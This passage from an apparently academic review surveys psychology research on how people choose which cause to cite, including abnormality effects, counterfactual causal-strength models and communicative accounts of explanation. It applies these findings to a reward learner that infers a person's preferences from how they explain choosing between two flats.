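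This evidence is weaker than it looks. The doctor had to judge whether the drug suited the patient, while the pharmacist only had to check the shelves, so their decisions differed in more than the breach of policy. A doctor who overrides a policy might also seem accountable for whatever follows, good or bad. The second story avoids both problems because wires make no decisions and nobody holds them accountable. In it, a machine short-circuits if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and the machine is designed so that only the black wire touches it. When both did, participants rated the red wire 4.9 as a cause and the black wire 2.7. The philosophers, who have more practice than most people at separating causation from blame, gave ratings of 5.3 and 3.5.

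Supporters of the ambiguity view then pointed out that moral violations affect judgements about people but not about inanimate objects. But *Causation and norms of proper functioning* argues that judgements about objects are highly sensitive to malfunction, which violates the kind of norm that applies to objects. It also reports that making an alternative more relevant by non-moral means changes causal judgements just as a norm violation does.

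Accountability therefore can't explain the whole pattern. It doesn't apply to dice or rolling balls, and the participants who watched the balls still showed the effect of rarity after learning the odds one clip at a time, so this way of learning does not in itself remove the effect. But Samland and Waldmann's result casts doubt on the effect of rules on judgements about people, where blame and imagined alternatives may both play a part. Kominsky and colleagues say only that their own findings need a different explanation, and do not reject the research on blame. The question is less pressing for ordinary choices between flats or robot routes, because nobody is to blame for a factor such as a quiet street.

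### What the pattern might be good for

Hitchcock and Knobe also argued that picking out abnormal factors is useful because they are usually the best ones to change. A student who failed a test would have avoided the F if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful to consider drinking less the night before. Woodward (2025) extends this argument to both halves of the pattern. If leaves are usually dry, someone who wants a fire should bring a match. If two diseases are each fatal, preventing the common one saves more lives. For someone who wants to prevent the fire or cause the death, changing either factor works equally well, so the factor people favour is never the worse one to change.

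He also defends Cheng's idea that people treat the question as a diagnosis. If either of two diseases could produce a patient's symptoms, a doctor should suspect the more common one. Similarly, when a fire needed both a match and dry leaves, people may ask what would explain the absence of a fire. A missing match is the more common explanation, so they select the match. A third proposal, which Icard, Kominsky and Knobe turned into a formula, is that people look for a cause that balances necessity and sufficiency.

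None of the three, on its most natural reading, predicts the even split when both balls were blocked. Woodward notes that the first could predict it if participants were thinking about how to repeat the failure rather than prevent it. This assumption saves the account but weakens it, because the account can then fit either result. The rarest factor is also not always the most useful one to name. When a malnourished patient dies of an infection, the particular infection is the rarer factor, but strengthening the patient's immune system would have protected against many infections. Woodward thinks people ought to name the malnutrition, but knows of no experiment on whether they do.

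### From events to choices

Flat A needed both its quiet and its short commute to beat flat B, so the pattern predicts that the person will name the quiet, which is rare, even though the commute contributed more (+2 against +1.5). A learner that assumed people name the largest contribution would wrongly conclude that the quiet contributed more. The answer also depends on what other flats in the city are like, so in a city full of quiet flats far from the offices, the same person with the same weights should say "because it's close to work".

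The rent also affects which reason the person names, even though nobody would give it as a reason for choosing A. Suppose the gap in rent were smaller, so that it contributed −1 instead of −3.2, while the person's weights and the differences in noise and commute stayed the same. Flat A would then win by 2.5. It would still win by 1 without the quiet, and by 0.5 without the short commute. Either advantage alone would be enough, so the pattern predicts that the person will name the commute, the common one.

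Explanations of a rejection may work differently again. Someone might turn down a flat that is both noisy and far from work when either problem alone would have been enough. This resembles the case where participants saw both balls blocked, in which rarity made no difference.

The person's own habits are another standard for what is normal. If they had always rented the cheapest flat they could find, choosing A would depart from their routine, like Mr Jones's scenic drive. They might then explain the choice by citing what was different this time, such as a new job with night shifts, and the learner would learn more about the occasion than about their lasting preferences.

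These are all predictions, and most of the evidence for them comes from judgements about events. In the experiments on pens, motion detectors and balls, observers judged outcomes, usually by rating a statement that the researchers had written. The ball experiment did use the word "because", which is closer to how people give reasons. Hilton and Slugoski studied explanations of other people's behaviour. The evidence on habits is weaker still, since Kahneman and Tversky asked what the family would wish had been different rather than what caused the accident. None of these researchers asked people to explain their own choices between options with rare and common features.

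Choices also differ from these events in ways that could matter. In the experiments, both causes contributed to the outcome, whereas the rent was a reason against choosing flat A. Participants knew how common each cause was because the researchers told or showed them. A flat hunter who has seen six flats, four of them quiet, may not know that quiet flats are rare in the city.

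## Causal strength: two models based on imagined alternatives

To learn from the explanation "because it's quiet", a reward learner needs an estimate of how much more likely that answer was than "because it's close to work". The experiments on abnormality showed which factor people tend to favour, but not by how much. Two models from psychology address this by calculating the causal strength of each factor. Both assume that people judge a cause by imagining other ways things could have gone, and they share an account of which alternatives people imagine. They differ in what they assume people work out from those alternatives.

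### A game with two boxes

Quillien and Lucas explain the models with a game of chance. One box contains one green ball and nine black ones, and another contains four blue balls and six black ones. A player draws a ball from each box without looking, and wins only if both are coloured. Alice draws the green ball and a blue one, so she wins.

A structural causal model of this game has three variables. G is 1 if the player draws green and 0 otherwise, B does the same for blue, and W is 1 if the player wins. A single equation gives the rule:

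W = G × B

G and B are "exogenous", meaning that nothing else in the model determines their values. The model instead gives G a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.4.

To find out what would have happened if Alice had not drawn the green ball, we set G to 0 (a change called an intervention), leave B at 1 and recalculate W. W becomes 0, so Alice would have lost. But she would also have lost without the blue ball, so this test alone can't explain why people usually consider the rarer ball more of a cause. Both models therefore vary more than one thing at a time.

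### Which alternatives people imagine

Someone thinking about how Alice's round could have gone might imagine rounds in proportion to how often they occur. Most of these imagined rounds would then have two black balls, which seems an odd alternative to what Alice actually drew. Lucas and Kemp had already developed a better rule to predict how people answer questions like "would Alice have won if she had drawn a black ball?" Quillien and Lucas apply it to causal judgements:

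SP(X = x) = s × δ(x) + (1 − s) × Pr(x)

SP is the "sampling propensity", the probability that variable X has the value x in an imagined case. Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of that value, and δ(x) is 1 if X actually had that value and 0 if it did not. For each exogenous variable separately, the person keeps the actual value with probability s, called the "stability", and otherwise draws a new value according to the ordinary probabilities.

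If s is 0.5, the green ball turns up in 55% of imagined rounds (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) and a blue ball in 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). If s is 0, the person ignores what Alice drew. As s approaches 1, the imagined rounds become copies of the real one.

*Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (Icard and Knobe, 2016) introduced the idea that sampling could explain the effect of abnormality. In that version, both frequency and rules affect how likely people are to imagine an event, so they often imagine a forbidden act not happening. The formula above includes only frequency.

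### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed that people check two things about a factor C and an outcome E. When they imagine a case without C, they ask whether C was necessary, so that E would not have happened without it. When they imagine a case with C, they ask whether C is sufficient to bring about E. The causal strength is a weighted average:

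strength = (1 − SP(C)) × necessity + SP(C) × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if removing C from the actual situation would have prevented E, and 0 otherwise. Quillien and Lucas calculate sufficiency as the share of imagined cases with neither C nor E in which adding C would produce E.

The green ball was necessary for the win, so its necessity is 1. Adding it to an imagined round produces a win only if there is also a blue ball, so with s at 0.5 its sufficiency is 0.70. Its strength is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.84. The same calculation gives 0.69 for the blue ball. The green ball scores higher mainly because it is rarer, so people more often imagine it missing, which is when its necessity counts.

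### Effect size

Quillien proposed the counterfactual effect size model in 2020. It borrows the statistical practice of expressing a treatment's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much something varies. In this model, a person imagines many background situations and works out how much an intervention on C would change E in each. The causal strength of C is the average change, multiplied by the standard deviation of C and divided by that of E.

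In the imagined rounds, switching from black to green turns a loss into a win 70% of the time. The standard deviation is 0.497 for the green ball and 0.487 for winning, so the green ball's strength is 0.70 × 0.497 / 0.487 = 0.72. The blue ball's strength is 0.52. A factor present in nearly every imagined case hardly varies, so it can account for little of the variation in the outcome.

If there is no confounding, such as a third variable that influences both the factor and the outcome, the effect size equals the ordinary correlation between the two across the imagined cases. This game has no confounding because the two draws are independent.

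With two independent factors, both models reduce to short formulas. Let p be the sampling propensity of the factor we are scoring, and q that of the other factor.

| Model | Outcome needs both factors | Either factor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity-sufficiency | 1 − p(1 − q) | p |
| Effect size | √[q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)] | √[p(1 − q) / (p + q − pq)] |

The effect size formulas follow from the definition of correlation. If the outcome needs both factors, its probability is pq, and the covariance of factor and outcome is pq − p × pq, or pq(1 − p). Dividing by the product of their standard deviations, √[p(1 − p)] and √[pq(1 − pq)], gives the formula in the table. If either factor is enough, the outcome's probability is p + q − pq, and the covariance is p(1 − p)(1 − q).

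As in the experiment with the rolling balls, both models favour the rarer factor when the outcome needs both factors, and the more common one when either is enough. Icard and colleagues predicted this reversal from their model and then confirmed it in two studies. The reversal also applies to rules. In one of their stories, which Quillien and Lucas retell, a computer bug deletes emails if anybody logs in, and two employees log in at once. People saw the employee who had permission as more of a cause, which is hard to explain if they were only looking for someone to blame.

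### Measuring the effect of probability

Most earlier studies had compared only "rare" events with "common" ones. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, varied the probabilities more finely. They told 999 people about Joe, who wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another, and showed them pictures of the boxes' contents. The shares of green and blue balls each ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of 10 points, which made 100 combinations. Most participants saw five of them and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that drawing the green ball caused Joe to win. Another 1,013 people did the same for a game in which either ball was enough to win.

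When Joe needed both balls, people gave the green ball more credit the rarer it was and the more common the blue ball was. When either was enough, they gave the green ball more credit the more common it was. Morris and colleagues compared the average credit people gave with a necessity-sufficiency model in which s was 0. The correlation was 0.73 in the first game and 0.64 in the second, where this model fit clearly better than the others they tested. In the first game, an older measure based on how much the green ball raised the chance of winning fit equally well.

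Even with these correlations, individual predictions can have sizeable errors. With 70% green and 40% blue balls, the formula gives 0.58, while the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.47. Ratings departed most from the overall trend when a draw was certain. In the first game, the green ball's rating was 0.27 when every ball in its box was green, below the 0.41 to 0.44 expected from the trend across the other conditions. When every ball in the other box was blue, the green ball's rating was 0.70, above the expected value of about 0.54. None of the models that Morris and colleagues tested captured all these effects.

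The effect size model was not among them, but its scores do fall sharply near certainty. With s at 0 and 50% blue balls, the green ball's score falls from 0.41 to 0.30 as its probability rises from 80% to 90%, then to 0 when it becomes certain. That last drop is too large, since people still gave a guaranteed green ball some credit. Someone explaining a choice may therefore occasionally mention a feature that every option in the city has.

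In the second game, people gave the green ball slightly less credit when blue balls were more common. This fits the effect size formula, which falls as q rises, but not the necessity-sufficiency formula for this game, which does not contain q. However, this drop in credit came mostly from the cases where a blue ball was certain, and two earlier papers had not found it.

### Experiments that separate the two models

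Quillien and Lucas first compared both models with data from nine earlier studies. Besides Joe's games, the studies covered how much people blamed or credited members of a team, and how much they thought each state that Biden won in 2020 had caused his victory. The effect size model fitted all nine well. But the necessity-sufficiency model also fitted well, as did a version of the effect size model with s at 0, so these data could not show which model was right.

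To tell the models apart, Quillien and Lucas designed new games with at least three possible causes. In the first, a player drew one ball from each of four urns and needed at least three coloured balls to win. Two urns had one coloured ball in ten, and the other two had nine in ten. The player drew four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary. Necessity is therefore 0, and the necessity-sufficiency model rates the likely draws as stronger causes. The effect size model rates the unlikely draws higher, because winning depends more on them across the imagined rounds. The 37 participants gave the unlikely draws an average rating of 6.45 out of 9, and the likely ones 5.35.

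In the second game, the player needed at least two coloured balls from three urns, where the chances of drawing one were 5%, 50% and 95%. If the player drew three coloured balls, the effect size model gives the highest score to the 50% urn, while the necessity-sufficiency model gives it to the 95% urn. The effect size model does so because in many imagined rounds the 95% urn yields a coloured ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the result depends on the 50% urn. The 275 participants rated the 50% urn 6.57 on average, the 5% urn 5.67 and the 95% urn 5.20. This is evidence against a simple rule that people name whatever is rarest.

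Another 267 people saw the same game, except that the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn and so needed both of the other balls. Participants rated the 5% urn above the 50% urn, 7.44 to 6.42. The odds and the rules had not changed, so people must have taken into account what happened. If s were 0, the scores for these two urns would have been the same in both versions.

The third game required an orange ball and at least one purple ball, and purple balls could be drawn from two urns. In the fourth, a ball fell past flippers that sent it left or right, as in pinball, and participants judged whether the top flipper had caused the player to win. They rated its causal role 7.11 if the flipper on the other side, which the ball never reached, pointed away from the goal, and 4.95 if it pointed towards the goal, because then the player would have won whichever way the top flipper sent the ball.

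For each model, Quillien and Lucas fitted a single value of s to the last three games. It was 0.73 for the effect size model and 0.15 for the necessity-sufficiency model. The table gives the correlations between each model's scores and people's average ratings.

| Game | Effect size, s = 0.73 | Necessity-sufficiency, s = 0.15 | Effect size, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three urns | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
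| Two colours | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| Pinball | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.08 |

The effect size model did better in two of the three games, and was also right about the four urns. In the game with two colours, it ranked the draws correctly within each version, but the necessity-sufficiency model also predicted how ratings differed between versions. Each correlation is based on only five or eight averages, and the researchers chose s to fit these same averages, so the figures probably overstate how well both models predict ratings. The low correlations in the last column are more informative, because they show how badly the effect size model does if it assumes that people ignore what happened.

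The details of the sampling rule also matter. Quillien and Lucas tried two variants that failed to reproduce the ratings. In one, people either copy the whole situation or redraw all of it, and in the other, they consider only the alternatives closest to reality.

### Uncertain links, pairs of causes and losses

In all these games the causes fully determined the outcome. Everyday causes are less reliable, so Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, taught 47 students about four hormones in mice. Hormone A "usually" produced hormone B, and either B or another hormone, C, could produce D. The students then saw five mice, each with a different combination of hormones. For each of the other hormones, they rated how strongly they agreed that D was present, or absent, because of it. They also answered questions about what would have happened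 if some hormone had been different.

All the models that Rehder and colleagues compared used effect size to measure causal strength, but they made different assumptions about how people imagine alternatives. The predictions of the two best models, one of which was the sampling rule with s, had a correlation of about 0.95 with the students' average causal ratings. For individual students, the correlation averaged only 0.73. The models also clearly missed some of the average ratings. When all four hormones were present, students gave more credit than the models predicted, especially to A, which affects D only through B.

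The students also differed widely in how much the actual mouse influenced them. The median s was 0.264, but a few students had values above 0.75 and others had values near 0. About a fifth were best described by a model in which the actual mouse has no influence on answers to questions about alternatives. A reward learner that uses one value of s for everybody would misjudge many people, even if the model were right in other respects.

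People can also name two causes together. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, repeated the game with three urns and asked 356 people about pairs of draws as well as single ones. People again rated the 50% urn highest among the single draws. Among the pairs, they preferred the 50% and 95% urns, even though they had not rated the 95% urn above the 5% urn alone. Both models predict this preference if they score "a coloured ball from both urns" as a single factor, but not if the scores of the single draws are added or averaged.

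Both models were poor predictors of people's causal judgments about losses. In a second experiment by Konuk and colleagues, a player drew from two urns with purple balls and two with yellow ones, and won with two purple or two yellow balls. In one round the player drew four white balls and lost. One white ball from each pair of urns would have been enough to lose, so the models assigned more causal strength to the more common white balls, whereas people favoured the rarer ones. The correlations between predictions and judgments were −0.38 for the effect size model and −0.42 for the necessity-sufficiency model.

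Judging by their ratings, people seemed to think that losing required all four white balls. When Konuk and colleagues added a parameter that let the models count losses this way, the correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87. The researchers suggest a parallel with ordinary language, where "the boys didn't do their homework" normally means that none of them did. If this carries over to choices, a reward learner should be careful about using the unmodified models when someone explains why they turned an option down.

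### Working out the two flats

Participants judged games and mice rather than their own preferences, so applying either model to a person's own choice is an extrapolation. But the calculation shows what the models would imply for a reward learner.

Suppose that the imagined cases differ only in whether flat A is quiet and whether it has a short commute, while flat B, the rent and the person's weights stay the same. Suppose also that the person knows how common these two features are in the city, and that they occur independently. They may not be independent in a real city. If central flats are both noisy and close to the offices, location is a confounder, and the simple formulas no longer apply.

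With s at 0.73, the sampling propensities are:

short commute: 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.973

quiet: 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 0.757

As before, the rent contributes −3.2, the commute +2 and the quiet +1.5, so flat A needs both advantages to win. The effect sizes are:

quiet: √[0.973 × 0.243 / (1 − 0.757 × 0.973)] = √(0.2364 / 0.2634) = 0.95

commute: √[0.757 × 0.027 / (1 − 0.757 × 0.973)] = √(0.0204 / 0.2634) = 0.28

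Almost every imagined version of flat A has a short commute, so whether the person takes it depends mainly on whether it is quiet. The necessity-sufficiency model gives the same order with a smaller gap:

quiet: 1 − 0.757 × 0.027 = 0.98

commute: 1 − 0.973 × 0.243 = 0.76

Now reduce the rent's contribution to −1, so that either advantage is enough. The effect sizes become:

commute: √[0.973 × 0.243 / (0.973 + 0.757 − 0.7366)] = √(0.2364 / 0.9934) = 0.49

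quiet: √[0.757 × 0.027 / (0.973 + 0.757 − 0.7366)] = √(0.0204 / 0.9934) = 0.14

This matches the earlier prediction that the reason would change to "because it's close to work" while the weights stayed the same. If the rent's contribution is in between, such as −1.8, the choice depends on the commute alone, because the short commute is enough to win without the quiet, but the quiet is not enough without the short commute.

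| Contribution of the rent | What flat A needs in order to win | Effect size: quiet / commute | Necessity-sufficiency: quiet / commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | both advantages | 0.95 / 0.28 | 0.98 / 0.76 |
| −1.8 | the short commute | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| −1 | either advantage | 0.14 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.97 |

The contributions of the quiet and the commute affect these scores only by determining which row applies. With the rent at −3.2, the quiet would still score 0.95 if it contributed only +0.3 and the commute contributed +3. Advantage-weighted selection would favour the commute in every row. If people select reasons as these models predict, a learner can infer from "because it's quiet" that the quiet made the difference, but can infer little about how much the person values it.

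The order of the two features does not depend on the value of s, as long as s is below 1. With the median from the hormone study, 0.264, the effect sizes are 0.94 for quiet and 0.19 for the commute when flat A needs both, and 0.16 and 0.80 when either is enough. How common the person thinks each feature is matters more. If four of the six flats they have seen were quiet and they take this as typical of the city, the scores when flat A needs both (with s back at 0.73) move closer together, to 0.87 for quiet and 0.46 for the commute. If they believed that more than 90% of flats were quiet, the order would reverse.

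The person could also name both features, "because it's quiet and close to work". Konuk and colleagues score such a pair as a single factor. When flat A needs both advantages to win, the pair has an effect size of 1, because the flat wins exactly when it has both. When either advantage is enough, the pair's effect size is only 0.14, well below that of the commute alone. So a person who names two reasons may be indicating that neither would have been enough alone.

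These scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.95 does not mean that 95% of people would mention the quiet. To use either model in the Bayesian formula, the learner needs a rule that converts the scores into the probability that a person names each feature.

The reversal also depends on how consistent people believe their choices to be. In the calculation, the person always takes the flat with the higher total. If they instead choose by the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 in each imagined case, the reversal disappears. The effect sizes are 0.29 for quiet and 0.12 for the commute when the rent contributes −3.2, and 0.25 and 0.16 when it contributes −1, so quiet is the reason in both cases. With β = 2, the commute has a slightly larger effect than quiet in the second case, 0.30 compared with 0.26. A learner that relied on the reversal would therefore need an estimate of how much randomness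 people allow for when they imagine choosing again, which none of these experiments measured.

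## Informativeness: naming the cause the listener can use

Neither causal-strength model includes the person who asks for the explanation. But people usually explain things to somebody, and a good answer for one listener can be useless to another. In an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson (1958), a physician might attribute a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, argue that the audience matters more here than the speaker's profession. A physician who had witnessed the crash and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted would not help the court by describing internal injuries.

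### Grice's maxims

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation generally cooperate. They say what they believe to be true, give enough information but not too much, stay relevant, and try to be clear. Listeners expect this, so they can work out more than the words literally mean.

The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom Kirfel and colleagues quote, applied this view to explanation in 1990. He described explaining as a relation between the explainer, what is explained, and the listener. Truthfulness rules out factors that played no part in the outcome. The maxim about the amount of information discourages listing every cause or repeating what the listener already knows.

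The maxims can conflict. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues imagine a car that often fails to start. It has worn spark plugs, which frequently cause this problem, and a damaged timing belt, which rarely does. Each repair costs about $300, and the owner plans to sell the car soon. A complete explanation of the failure would mention both faults, but mentioning only the spark plugs will save the owner money.

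### From maxims to probabilities

The rational speech act framework, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, models this kind of cooperation mathematically. Harding and colleagues apply it to explanations. They start with a simple meaning, on which "E because C" is true if C actually contributed to E. When either of two factors would have been enough, both count as causes. This meaning doesn't favour one cause over another, so the context of the conversation has to explain which one people name.

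The calculation begins with a "literal listener", who takes the statement at face value. This listener has a probability for each way things might have been, sets it to zero wherever the statement would be false, and rescales the rest. For example, Bob sees that Alice has a tan. He knows she could have got it from a tanning salon, or from a trip to Rome if it was sunny there. Alice tells him she has a tan because she was in Rome. If it had not been sunny, the trip would not have caused the tan, so Bob learns that it was sunny even though Alice did not mention the weather.

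The speaker considers what this listener would do after each possible statement, and chooses between the statements accordingly:

P(statement | situation) ∝ exp(β × (usefulness − cost))

Usefulness is the reward the literal listener can expect from acting on the statement. Cost is the effort of saying and understanding it. As in the Bradley-Terry rule, a speaker with a large β nearly always picks the best option.

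Suppose a thatched house catches fire during a drought, and Bob, a neighbor who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not whether such fires depend only on thatch, depend only on drought, require both, or can result from either one. In fact they require both. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" would each rule out one of his four possibilities, so they are equally informative, but only the thatch matters for deciding whether to replace his roof. Harding and colleagues score replacing the roof at 0, and keeping it at −1 if thatch can cause fires and +1 if it can't. If Bob's own β is 1, he replaces the roof with probability 0.73 after hearing about the thatch, 0.58 after hearing about the drought, and 0.62 if he hears nothing. A helpful speaker will therefore mention the thatch.

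The last step adds a "pragmatic listener", who thinks about why the speaker chose this statement:

P(situation | statement) ∝ prior(situation) × P(statement | situation)

A reward learner uses its selection model in the same way, except that it wants to know the speaker's weights.

This listener can learn something even from a cause they already knew about. In another of Harding and colleagues' examples, Bob arrives late and sees that Charlie is cross. He knows that his lateness is part of the reason, but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and says "because you were late". Taken literally, this tells Bob nothing new. But he was already going to apologise for being late, so if the birthday had also been a cause, mentioning it would have been more useful. Bob can therefore conclude that Charlie is not cross about the birthday.

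### When the speaker does not know what the listener wants

Speakers often don't know what decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues suggest that speakers then give information that would help the listener control the outcome in general. They represent this with a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks one factor to change. The score is the probability that changing this factor would change the outcome, across all the situations that might come up.

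Suppose 20% of houses in the area have thatched roofs and, independently, there is a drought 80% of the time. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the thatch makes a difference only during a drought, so thatch scores 0.8. If either is enough, changing the thatch makes a difference only when there is no drought, so thatch scores 0.2.

| Factor the listener changes | Thatch alone causes fires | Drought alone causes fires | Fires need both | Either is enough |
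|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatch | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Drought | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A literal listener who hears "because of the thatch" rules out the second column of scores and considers the other three equally likely. Changing the thatch then scores (1 + 0.8 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.67 on average, and changing the drought scores 0.33, so the listener changes the thatch. By the same reasoning, a listener who hears "because of the drought" changes the drought.

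The speaker knows which column is true and wants the listener to pick the factor with the higher score. That factor is the thatch, which is rare, if fires need both factors, and the drought, which is common, if either is enough. The experiments with rolling balls showed the same pattern, and Harding and colleagues derive it without assuming that people find rare events more causal.

### What listeners infer from a reason

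If speakers follow this pattern, listeners should be able to infer facts about the situation from the explanation they hear. Kirfel and colleagues tested this with the rolling balls and with an animated version of the office motion detector, in which a boss had told one of two employees to stay away. In their first experiment, 154 participants saw both balls get through or both employees come in, and then chose an explanation. They chose the abnormal cause 89% of the time when the outcome needed both causes, and 32% of the time when either was enough.

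The participants then saw a diagram of a similar case that did not show which cause was abnormal. They read that Ben had explained the outcome by citing one cause, such as ball A. On a scale where 100 meant they were sure that Ben's cause was the abnormal one, their answers averaged 85 when the outcome needed both causes and 41 when either was enough. The second figure is close to the midpoint of 50, so the participants learned much less from Ben's explanation when either cause was enough.

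In the second experiment, 143 people saw which cause was abnormal but not whether the outcome needed both. On a scale where 100 meant they were sure that it did, they averaged 74 if Ben named the abnormal cause and 27 if he named the normal one. We can compare this with Bayes' rule. These participants themselves chose the abnormal cause 87% of the time when the outcome needed both, and 33% of the time when either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, an abnormal cause makes the first one 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.73 likely, almost exactly what people answered. For a normal cause the result is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67) = 0.16, so people were more cautious than they should have been. (The paper gives 0.275 for this case, but that is just one minus the unrounded first result.)

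People seem to draw these inferences by asking what they would have said themselves. In the second experiment, 80 participants chose the abnormal cause when the outcome needed both causes and the normal one when either was enough. Their answers about Ben differed by 59 points depending on which cause he named. Among the 44 who always chose the abnormal cause, the difference was only 31 points. A reward learner has no habits of its own for choosing which cause to name, and it should not assume that all speakers have the same habits.

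Explanations can be useful even if nobody chose them for their usefulness. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues asked 156 people to work out which parts of a three-part device activated which others. Some people only watched which parts lit up, some only got explanations, and some got both. The explanations, such as "B activated because A activated", came from a robot that was truthful but did not try to be informative. After ten trials, people who only watched had 44% of the connections right, and people who only got explanations had 71%. People who got both did no better than those who only got explanations, at 67%, although an ideal learner would have done better with both. For 48 of the 53 people who got both, a model that ignored what they had seen predicted their answers better than one that used it.

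### Explanations as advice

The manipulation game stands in for a listener whose goals are unknown. *Do as I explain* instead gave the listener a definite goal. Its 590 participants played a game with two switches, one with an 80% chance of turning on and the other with a 20% chance. Depending on the version, a team won or lost a point if both switches came on, or if at least one did. After a round in which both came on, a teammate who did not know the odds asked why the team had won or lost the point. The teammate could then influence one switch in the next round, so the best explanation identified the switch the teammate should influence.

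The table gives the chance of a good result in some of the twelve conditions.

| Rule | What the teammate can do | If they pick the rare switch | If they pick the common switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on wins a point | turn one switch on | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Either on wins a point | turn one switch on | 1 | 1 |
| Either on loses a point | turn one switch off | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Both on loses a point | lower one switch's chance by 20 points | 1 | 0.88 |
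| Both on loses a point | lower one switch's chance to 10% | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The last two rows have the same causes with the same probabilities, but the better switch depends on what the teammate can do. A causal-strength formula that uses only the probabilities and the rule would give the same result for both rows.

Participants tended to name the switch that the teammate should pick. They could also answer that both explanations were equally good, and they did this more often than they had called the switches equally good when choosing one for themselves. A model based only on usefulness had a correlation of 0.61 with the explanations people chose. Adding a preference for accuracy raised the correlation to 0.81. The accurate answer was defined as saying that both explanations were equally good, since both switches had been causes. The improvement therefore mostly reflects people's reluctance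 to single out one cause when they didn't have to. Someone explaining a choice of flat in their own words may feel this reluctance less, because nobody is offering them a neutral answer.

### What the listener already knows

Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication*, studied explanations that correct a listener's mistaken beliefs. They showed one hundred participants scenarios in which Alice is taking Bob to buy a snack, and partway there he asks why they are going this way. Alice may need cash, a street or a shop may be closed, or the bank workers may be on strike. Participants ticked the facts that Alice should mention.

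In the researchers' model, Alice works out what Bob believes from his question and from the earlier turns he did not ask about. She then chooses facts that will make her route less surprising, now and later. The model applies a penalty for each fact she gives and a second penalty, the "social cost", for telling Bob something he already knows, which might seem condescending. The model accounted for 88% of the variation in how often people ticked each fact. Without the second penalty, this fell to 51%, because the model kept adding facts that people left out, such as that the main street was open.

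These results fit the idea that people avoid repeating what the listener knows, but people might also leave out an open street just because it is normal. A better test is a scenario where Bob has already followed Alice past one turn without asking about it. That turn would have surprised him unless he knew that one of the shops was closed. When he asks about the next turn, people prefer to tell him that Alice doesn't need cash, rather than that the shop is closed. However, removing this kind of inference about what Bob knows lowered the model's fit only from 88% to 86%, so it mattered in few of the 15 scenarios.

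### Two flats, several listeners

The person who chose flat A first explains the choice to a friend who hasn't seen it. The friend takes explanations at face value and knows that nearly all flats in the city have a short commute but few are quiet. If the person says "because it's quiet", the friend will assume that the flat also has a short commute, and will be right about both. If the person says "because it's close to work", the friend will probably imagine a noisy flat.

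A stranger who knows nothing about the city can't infer the short commute, so the person has to say "it's quiet and close to work" to convey the same information. Harding and colleagues describe a similar case in which two roommates have both drunk Bob's milk, which Dana does often and Charlie rarely. If Bob knows their habits, telling him that Charlie took some is nearly enough, because he already suspects Dana. If the extra words are too much trouble, the person may give the stranger only one reason, but this calculation gives no reason to choose the quiet over the commute.

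What the listener is going to do also matters. Suppose the friend offers to look for another flat at the same rent as A, which the person would again compare with B. Because the rent contributes −3.2, the person will want the new flat only if it is both quiet and close to work. If the two features are independent, nine in ten quiet flats in this city are also close to work, but only one in ten flats close to work is quiet, so "because it's quiet" is a much better guide. If the friend were looking in a town where most flats are quiet but few are close to the person's work, "because it's close to work" would be better. If the rent contributed only −1, either advantage would be enough, so the friend would find a suitable flat whichever reason they heard. In that case, the preference for the common feature that we expected from the experiments on events might disappear.

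Finally, the friend might have to choose for the person between a quiet flat far from work and a noisy one nearby, both at the same rent. The friend would then benefit most from knowing that a short commute (+2) matters more to the person than quiet (+1.5). For this listener, the most informative reason is also the one with the largest contribution, as advantage-weighted selection assumes.

### Does communication replace causal strength?

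The manipulation game and the causal-strength models are closely related. When factors are either present or absent, the score in the game equals ΔP, an older measure of how much a cause raises the probability of its effect. If the listener's situations come from the sampling rule that Quillien and Lucas use, the score is the average change that their effect size model then scales by standard deviations. Harding and colleagues suggest that people who judge causal strength are imagining a listener who plays this game.

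The basic game's scores don't depend on what actually happened, which causes a problem with the three urns, where a player needed two coloured balls. An urn's score is the probability that exactly one of the other two yields a coloured ball, which is 0.905 for the 50% urn and 0.5 for the 5% and 95% urns. These scores correctly rank the 50% urn first when all three balls are coloured. They stay the same when the ball from the 95% urn is black, but people then favoured the 5% urn. With the sampling rule and s at 0.73, the 5% urn correctly ranks first in this case, scoring 0.68 to the 50% urn's 0.62.

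Communication therefore seems better suited to explaining why the causal-strength models take the form they do than to replacing them. A speaker still needs to judge which factor made the difference in a particular case, and the models describe how people do that. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes an effective treatment but recovers for an unrelated reason. The treatment might be worth recommending, but it doesn't explain the recovery.

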